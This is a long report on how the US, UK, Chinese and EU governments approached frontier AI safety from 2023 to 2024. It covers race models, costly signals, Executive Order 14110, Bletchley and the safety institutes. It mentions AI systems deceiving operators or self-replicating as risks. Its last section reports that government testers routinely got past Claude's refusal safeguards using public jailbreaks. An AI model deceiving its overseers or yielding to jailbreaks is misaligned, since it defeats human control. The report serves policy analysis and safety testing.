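# How Governments Have Positioned Themselves on Frontier AI Safety Since 2023

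## What government conduct can show about incentives

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. Since 2023 the governments of the United States, China and Britain, and the institutions of the European Union, have written orders and laws about such models, founded institutes to test them, bought them for military use, restricted sales of the chips used to develop and run them, and negotiated over them. Safety here covers misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. No government has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so what governments have done about these risks is the best available evidence of how one would treat safety if it did.

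Companies build frontier AI, and most of the leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best Chinese companies are some months behind. The field is small because the work is so expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since a frontier model needs huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make. That concentration also helps regulators use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies to a model. The usual figure when Belfield wrote was 10²⁶ operations, about five times his estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Computation is only a proxy for danger, but officials use it because they can count it before training starts, whereas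 a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards.

### What a lead is worth

A lead-holder is the company, government or coalition whose AI is clearly ahead of every rival's. AI already helps build better AI, so a small lead might compound into a large one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which a state can get the outcomes it wants across every form of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They are not at all sure that AI will make this possible, because the state would also need to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. But rivals may fear it anyway, and that fear alone could tempt them into a preventive war.

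A lead is useful for safety because the leading country can pause while the follower catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which at the start supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it needs twelve months rather than six to draw level. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a published scenario, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not measure China's position. The follower also needs less time to catch up after a long pause, because computing power keeps growing. If both countries stop and the follower secretly restarts after two years, it closes the same gap in under six months.

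The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this into a policy proposal in June 2024, arguing that the United States should race to a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the plan relies on several assumptions. China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and the monopoly would have to stay out of the hands of a would-be dictator at home. The US government would also have to want to spend its lead on safety, and nobody knows whether a government in that position would.

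### Three expectations

One might expect governments to take catastrophic risk more seriously than companies do, because they answer for the whole public. The economic argument is that a company that speeds up keeps the gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. That rule counts only what the labs themselves stand to gain or lose. A government that also counted the public's losses would have a further reason for caution, although it would have to weigh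 them against customers' gains from faster progress.

However, a government answers for its own public, and a catastrophe would not stop at the border, so a state that speeds up, like a lab, bears only part of the danger. Gan attributes most of the gap in catastrophe risk, about 65 per cent in the main calibration, to the contest for the commercial prize, and the rest to harm that each lab leaves out of its calculations. At a lower assumed risk, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. A government can end a contest among its own companies by binding them all to one rule, but it cannot bind a foreign state in this way.

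This leads to the rivalry expectation, which is that governments give up safety when a rival seems close. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure by that measure. Defeat by the rival is also an immediate risk, whereas the danger from AI that pursues the wrong goals lies in the future. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it a mistake, partly because leads don't last: the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Even if Abiri is right that governments gain little by dropping safeguards, they may still drop them.

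There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward; an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own chance of a setback at the end. The experiment found neither of the two preregistered effects, one from the size of the risk and the other from a player's taste for risk. In a later, exploratory analysis, players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. That result is shaky because it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. There is stronger evidence that players copied an opponent who had just made an unsafe move. The players were individuals risking their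 own winnings, and officials who risk other people's lives may be more or less careful.

The state-security expectation is that governments act mainly on threats to their own security and control, whether or not there is a race. Belfield surveyed the rules that had appeared by September 2024 and judged that national security concerns had driven them, above all the worry that AI would help malicious people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A government that acted this way would test models for hacking ability, guard them against theft and resent any company that refused its orders. It would worry about losing control of AI only once that seemed to threaten the state.

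In practice the three motives overlap. Officials who test a model for hacking ability before its release may be protecting the public, themselves, or both, and a government that believed an AI system could escape human control would have a selfish reason to prevent it. So the most useful episodes are those where the motives conflict, as when a safeguard restricts the armed forces, or when officials abandon a rule they had accepted until a rival caught up.

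### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

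Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let *L* be the leader's margin over the runner-up. How safe the leader can afford to be depends on what the follower would do. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can still win by dropping below *s* − *L*, because it has to make up the margin by skipping precautions. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *L* to it, the chance that its own hurried project succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*): the chance that the leader's project succeeds, times the value of that success to the follower. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

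*s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is *L*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5, the follower would win by choosing safety just under 0.3, because it places no value on the leader's success. At enmity 0.5, the same lead supports safety of 0.4. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and it gains nothing by doing so because standing back is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). More competitors raise the risk because they shrink the likely lead. With capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity at 1, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of two in three for two teams and five in six for five.

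The model gives all teams the same enmity, but its derivation depends on the follower's. By that reasoning, American companies' room for caution would depend on how much Beijing fears an American win. If a policy widens the American lead but also increases that fear, the two effects can cancel out. A lead of 0.3 at enmity 0.75 supports the same safety level, 0.4, as a lead of 0.2 at enmity 0.5.

The formula gives the safety that a lead allows, and the leader in the model uses all of it because it knows the odds and has nothing to gain from being further ahead. A real government might not, either because it doubts the danger or because it prefers a bigger lead to a safer one. Behavior can also depend on the actual size of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race, slow down or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances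 at a steady rate. In one possible equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader goes some distance past what is safe and then pauses until safety or the rival catches up. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, mutual racing cannot last, and in between, either mutual racing or the pattern with pauses can hold. Fudenberg and Koh think that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

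The models give different results on openness, which matters for any government that inspects AI or publishes what it finds. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who model states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy gives firms more reason to break a mutual pause, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

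Hostility and trust matter in all of this work. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology early if it is weak or if hostility is moderate. The worrying case is a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms with little confidence in each other's rationality race until disaster is certain, while firms with a lot of confidence almost always stop. A government that wants to avoid the race therefore has to convince its rival that it means what it says.

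### Costly signals

Words alone seldom do this, since a government that does not mean them can say them too. A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI and described four ways in which a signal can carry a cost:

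- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a state pays for testing facilities or sets up a licensing scheme.
- Instalment costs fall later and keep falling, as with continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back through its later conduct. The brief's examples include investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

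With this in mind, the things governments do about AI safety fall into a rough order, from cheap to dear.

| Act | What it costs a government that does not mean it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Some reputation, if anyone holds officials to it | Officials can sign and then do nothing |
| Voluntary arrangement with companies | Staff time and some goodwill | Companies can walk away without penalty |
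| Funded institution | Money and scarce experts, every year | The sum may be trivial for a state, and a successor can change the mission |
| Binding rule | A political fight, and slower or dearer work for the country's own companies | Legislators can set thresholds that few models reach, or put off enforcement |
| Restraint that costs the state part of its own lead | Ground lost to a rival | The government may have yielded for some other reason, such as trade |

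A voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company or state that no law enforces, belongs in the top two rows. For example, the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

The order is only a guide. An expensive policy shows that a government wanted something badly, but not what it wanted. Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or services abroad, cost a country's own chip makers substantial sums, but a wish to stay ahead explains them at least as well as a wish to be careful. Cheap measures are most informative when a government drops them. Signing a declaration proves little, but a government that will not keep even a small testing institute running shows how little it will spend on safety.

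A refusal to slow down is harder to interpret, because a government could refuse in good faith. In Gan's model of two countries, some domestic safety rules lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's risk. These rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower is close enough to catch up and build very capable but less safe systems. Officials who took that argument seriously would decline to restrain their companies unilaterally, and outsiders could not distinguish them from officials who did not care about safety. Their response to a mutual pause, or to safeguards that barely slow development, would be better evidence of their motives.

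Patell and Guest write about promises not to use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival, but much of their reasoning also applies to promises about safety. They argue that a state that expects to dominate all others has even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm until it does. It will therefore pay any upfront cost the peaceful state would, and money already spent will not restrain it later. They see more promise in arrangements under which the state would lose something large, such as assets held in escrow, at the moment it broke its word, but nobody has tried this with AI.

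### How far the evidence reaches

Only three governments and the European Union have a substantial record on frontier AI, and only the United States has companies in the lead. The evidence on how a government acts when its companies are ahead therefore comes from one country over four years.

The governing party changed in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. A policy change after an election may reflect one party's preferences and be weak evidence of what any government in the same position would do. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. The people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay, possibly most of all when overwhelming power comes within reach. A policy that survives a change of party is therefore better evidence about incentives than anything a single administration does.

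AI capabilities rose throughout this period, so a government that ignored loss of control in 2023 and acted on it in 2026 may have kept the same priorities and responded to more alarming models. The gap between rival countries also changed, as did officials' impressions of it, which may not have been accurate. Rendall and colleagues, for example, doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. Because the danger and the rivalry were both changing, a change of policy seldom has one clear cause.

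No government has built the leading model. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because a state can buy what companies make and may work more closely with them as the stakes rise. But an official running the leading project would face different temptations from one regulating a company, because slowing down would delay the government's own work. Such an official would also have less to fear from abroad, whereas every government in this record has acted while its rivals were strong enough to retaliate. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which conduct under today's constraints may be a poor guide to conduct once AI has removed them.

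## 2023: the first safety commitments in Washington, London and Beijing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months it had about 100 million monthly users. In a March 2023 white paper, British ministers argued that writing rules for the models behind such products would be premature and might stifle innovation. Three months later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety.

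*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the events in between, which were mostly attempts at persuasion. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely, also signed it. The three company heads met Sunak that month too and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

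British ministers changed course largely because people who built the technology told them it was dangerous. No AI disaster had prompted any of this, so expert warnings can evidently be enough to make a government take up catastrophic risk. Sunak also wanted economic growth and for Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Washington had started from a different concern, and had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT came out.

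### Washington: promises in July, reports from October

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced safety commitments by seven AI companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. Under the first, companies would red-team new models with help from independent experts. Red-team testers act like attackers to find flaws, and they would check whether a model made it easier to develop biological or chemical weapons, how well it could hack, and whether it could copy itself.

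The companies also pledged to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training), reward outsiders who reported faults, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. The remaining pledges cover labels for AI-generated images and audio, research on harms such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

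The pledges that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies also remained free to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier, could therefore sign without changing its plans. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, argued in a commentary (CNAS, 2023) that if people can use a model to threaten national security, there should probably be limits on how widely its developer can distribute it.

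The text sets no deadlines, names no inspector and provides for no penalties. It is therefore a voluntary arrangement with companies, the least demanding kind of act after a bare declaration. Some of the pledges also matched what the companies would have done for commercial reasons, such as protecting the weights of models that had been expensive to train.

Still, the White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. In its fact sheet on the commitments, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces, officials promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Because these promises were public, critics could hold officials to them. The order followed within about three months, but Congress did not pass the legislation while Biden was in office.

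Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerns other matters, such as workers, privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. The part that bears most directly on frontier AI is a short passage in which he told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers within 90 days. For legal authority he used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents power over industry for the sake of national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. This spared him a vote in Congress. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required developers to keep the government informed about:

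- any training of a covered model, under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third example meant that a binding American text covered loss of control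 by the end of 2023.

Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A computing cluster counted as large if it was in a single data centre, had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

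At full speed, a cluster that just meets the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take 29 days. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, a company could have trained a model of that size on the same cluster in six days, and would have had to report the cluster but not the model.

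So the threshold probably covered no model on sale when Biden signed the order. However, Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the most capable models was growing fourfold each year. At that pace, developers would need about 14 months to go from GPT-4's level to the threshold. European legislators, who were then working on the AI Act, settled on a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which a handful of models already exceeded.

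The reporting duty gave officials no power to block a release or halt a training run, and it set no minimum standard of safety. If a company found that its model gave good instructions for making biological weapons, it had to report the result, but the order still allowed it to release the model. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted in certain areas, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The next president could also revoke the order with a signature, and Donald Trump did so, on 20 January 2025 according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

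The reporting duty was nevertheless a binding rule, which puts it near the demanding end of the scale. It was among the least demanding binding rules, because a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can afford to write reports about them, and the reports did not slow it down. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner counts only two main categories of rules on AI and cloud companies in the whole order and considers both minor compared with the controls of 2026.

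The order's provisions on cloud companies closely fit the state-security expectation. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports required from developers are harder to classify. Their legal basis was national defence, and much of what companies had to report concerned theft and weapons. But companies also had to report tests of whether a model could replicate itself, which could be dangerous even without a foreign enemy.

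### London: a testing team and a summit

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. This was largely industrial policy, intended to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe and reliable models. In June the government shifted the taskforce's focus to safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter calling for a pause, to lead it. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

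In the first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth wrote that the science ministry had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, with three years of experience. He measured the taskforce's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier. The total was over 50 after 11 weeks, and the second progress report, also titled *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), put it at 150 by 30 October. This measure is odd because one senior professor can add more to it than several good engineers. But the team did grow, and it had more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024).

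Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, said the hardest part of building it was persuading leading researchers to join, because the government could not match what companies paid. The effort to recruit them is better evidence that the government was serious than the taskforce's budget alone, because a government that only wanted to look concerned could have hired generalists.

The taskforce's advisory board shows how closely the motives overlapped. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers known for their concern about catastrophic risk, as well as a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Apollo Research, one of the taskforce's partners, studied deceptive behaviour in models and helped the taskforce understand how humans might lose control of AI.

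On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which it did at the start of November. He said that only the people who built frontier models were testing them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". In the same speech he said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, gave it the job of testing advanced models, researching safety and sharing what it learned. Its staff would examine four areas: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators or replicate on its own. The institute was not a regulator, and it would not certify any model as safe or be responsible for release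 decisions.

The institute also had no legal right to see a model, so companies could refuse access without breaking any law. In June the leading companies had promised the taskforce early access, and the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), argued that companies should want such a body because only governments can run tests related to national security, which require very sensitive knowledge.

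UK AISI was a funded institution, which puts it in the middle of the scale. It is the clearest case in 2023 of a government paying to understand catastrophic risk. Ministers promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Ritchie and colleagues say that Britain's £100 million greatly exceeded what the American and European equivalents received. The sum was small for the state as a whole, at 0.5% of the £20 billion the government planned to invest in research and development the following year. Britain also gave up little by testing models carefully, because it was not leading in AI. Its best-known AI company, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014.

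The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Among the sources of risk, they listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do something its makers did not want.

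The wording on action is much softer. The governments resolved to identify risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and no country took on a duty that another could accuse it of breaching. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI takeover, a reaction posted with *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the declaration did not mention takeover or extinction. Its writer still found the wording slightly better than expected, "maybe B+", and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that had signed.

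Signing a declaration is the easiest kind of act for a government, but getting China to sign this one was politically difficult for Sunak. Hawks in his own party opposed inviting Beijing, and his team went ahead because it thought an agreement without China would mean far less. The summit also produced some practical work. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing. Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI risk, which would summarise the evidence and make no policy recommendations.

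### Beijing: binding rules on content, declarations on control

Unlike the United States and Britain, China issued binding rules in July 2023 that, in practice, a chatbot had to satisfy before the public could use it. Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe these Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services as an attempt to mitigate the risks of such services. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, take steps against discrimination, protect users' personal information, label generated images and video, and remove illegal content. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

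Much of the content that the measures forbid is political, including calls to subvert state power or split the country. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* highlights the political requirement in its title. The measures also ban terrorism, pornography and harmful false information, but they do not mention biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of control. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a very dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without being covered. That is a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a model could escape its operators' control before any customer had used it.

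The measures are binding, so they rank high on the scale of cost. China accepted delays for its own chatbots that American companies did not face at home, and mainly gained control over what the chatbots told the public. This is good evidence that a government will slow its companies down when it thinks its own authority is at stake, as the state-security expectation predicts. It is weak evidence of how a government would respond to catastrophic risk. The review could still matter for that risk later, since officials who already examine chatbots for political content could also examine them for other dangers.

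Beijing settled for less political control than it first sought. In the April draft, regulators proposed a government review of every model and fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version limited the review to services for the public and dropped the fines, according to The Decoder, which cited Reuters and CNN. A wish to keep up with American companies could explain the change, but so could lobbying or a weak economy.

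China's actions on catastrophic risk in 2023 were declarations. In July its ambassador told the UN Security Council that safety and human control of AI should come first, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). On 18 October President Xi Jinping announced a broader set of principles at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for tests based on a system's level of risk and for developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also calls for international cooperation against terrorists' use of AI and supports discussion within the United Nations of a new institution to govern the technology.

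The same document also deals at length with China's place in the world. In it, Beijing called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposed forming "exclusive groups" to hold others back. It also objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a plain reference to American chip controls, which Washington had tightened the day before. China would have gained from any of these demands being met, so the initiative reveals little about what China would give up for safety. The demands do show resentment, which matters in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues because a leader has less room for caution when the follower dreads its victory. China was the likeliest follower, and it was complaining that the United States, the leader, was trying to hold it back.

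Two weeks later China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that China was willing to talk to all sides about AI regulation, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation also pressed for developing countries to have more say. None of this required Beijing to change its position, because it had been calling for human control of AI since at least July and the declaration left each country to regulate according to its national circumstances.

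Signing the Bletchley declaration required little of governments, but it may still have had an effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that concern about catastrophic risk had grown within China's AI community in the year after Bletchley, and that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. The declaration may have given Chinese researchers a respectable way to raise the subject with officials. But AI also improved a lot over that year, and concern might have grown anyway.

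### Were the commitments too vague, or too kind to incumbents?

ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some observers wanted more specific commitments. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave national security risks and then declined to act on them. Kyle wanted binding requirements for companies that built powerful models. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones had already dismissed the government's plans for existing regulators as "toothless exhortation".

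Sunak replied that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He had a point, since the science ministry employed one frontier AI researcher that June, and a detailed safety standard written in such conditions might well have been useless or harmful. But his argument is much weaker against a duty to report, because reports help officials learn. Biden imposed such a duty in the same week that Sunak hosted the summit, and Britain could have required the same of any company that sold frontier models there. It relied instead on promises of access, which were quicker to obtain and less likely to annoy the companies, but which a company could later interpret as it liked.

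The other complaint was that frontier rules would help the leading companies. Ritchie and colleagues cite critics who feared that such rules would centralise power or waste effort on speculative threats to national security. The companies' conduct encouraged the suspicion that they would benefit. The heads of three of them had urged Sunak to lead a summit, and in May OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models. A large firm with many lawyers might have found it easier to comply with licensing than a start-up would.

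Supporters of frontier rules answered that governments could apply them only to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most companies alone. They were right about 2023. A start-up that trained a model with 10²⁵ operations did not have to report it to Washington, the July commitments bound only the companies that had made them, and neither Washington nor London took up licensing. Rules this light are unlikely to have kept a competitor out. The leading companies' real advantage was information, because they ran most of the tests of the most advanced models and, as the UK government acknowledged when it founded its institute, outsiders could not verify the results.

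## 2024: safety institutes, company pledges and national security rules

During 2024, American and British officials began running their own tests on some of the leading companies' models before public release. Britain's institute, UK AISI, was already operating, and the Biden administration had set up a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after the executive order of October 2023. Neither institute could require companies to provide a model, so both depended on voluntary access.

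UK AISI struggled at first to get the pre-release access that developers had promised. In April 2024, three of four developers had still not provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cited Politico.

On 29 August, US AISI announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It would also suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with UK AISI. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have withdrawn. Biden's executive order also did not require companies to let officials test their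 models, only to report their own tests.

### How an institute tests a model

That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out how they went about it:

1. The company gave both institutes access to a pre-release version for a limited period.
2. Staff ran trial tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results, looking for anything that held the model back artificially, such as a confusing prompt.
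3. They fixed those problems and ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, wrote up their findings and shared the first of them with the company before it released the model.

The trial run matters because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, which the software carried out inside a sealed-off virtual computer. The software then added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This cycle repeated until the model finished or reached its step limit.

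US AISI tested models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. Both institutes tested hacking with challenges of the kind used to train security specialists. Neither had a direct test of whether a model could escape human control. The closest tests were tasks in software and AI development, including one in which the model had to make another AI model faster or more accurate. An AI system that did this well could speed up the development of its own successors.

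The institutes compared each new model with several already on sale. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The best comparison model's score is in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
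| US AISI: improving an AI model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither Claude nor o1 was far more capable than the models already available. On the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges and its best rival solved 14, but with so few challenges the margin of error is about seven percentage points. o1 solved 18, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. In biology, Claude did worse than the experts on nearly every type of question, but with specialist software from US AISI, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

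The scores also depended heavily on how the testers ran the tests. In the results published in November, no model solved more than 36 per cent of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, but in December one of the same models solved 46 per cent. Claude's score on the task of improving an AI model fell from 57 per cent in November to at most 49 per cent in December. The institutes had reworked their software in between because o1 had trouble using tools, and this may explain part of the change. A government that wanted to set a legal limit on hacking ability would have needed more consistent measurements.

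The most worrying result was that both institutes got past the safeguards that are supposed to make Claude refuse harmful requests. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to do this, and most of them worked. UK AISI succeeded routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was defensible, since its dangerous abilities were modest and a company has other ways to prevent misuse. But the institutes could only advise, so they could not have stopped the release if they had disagreed. They also warned readers not to treat their results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

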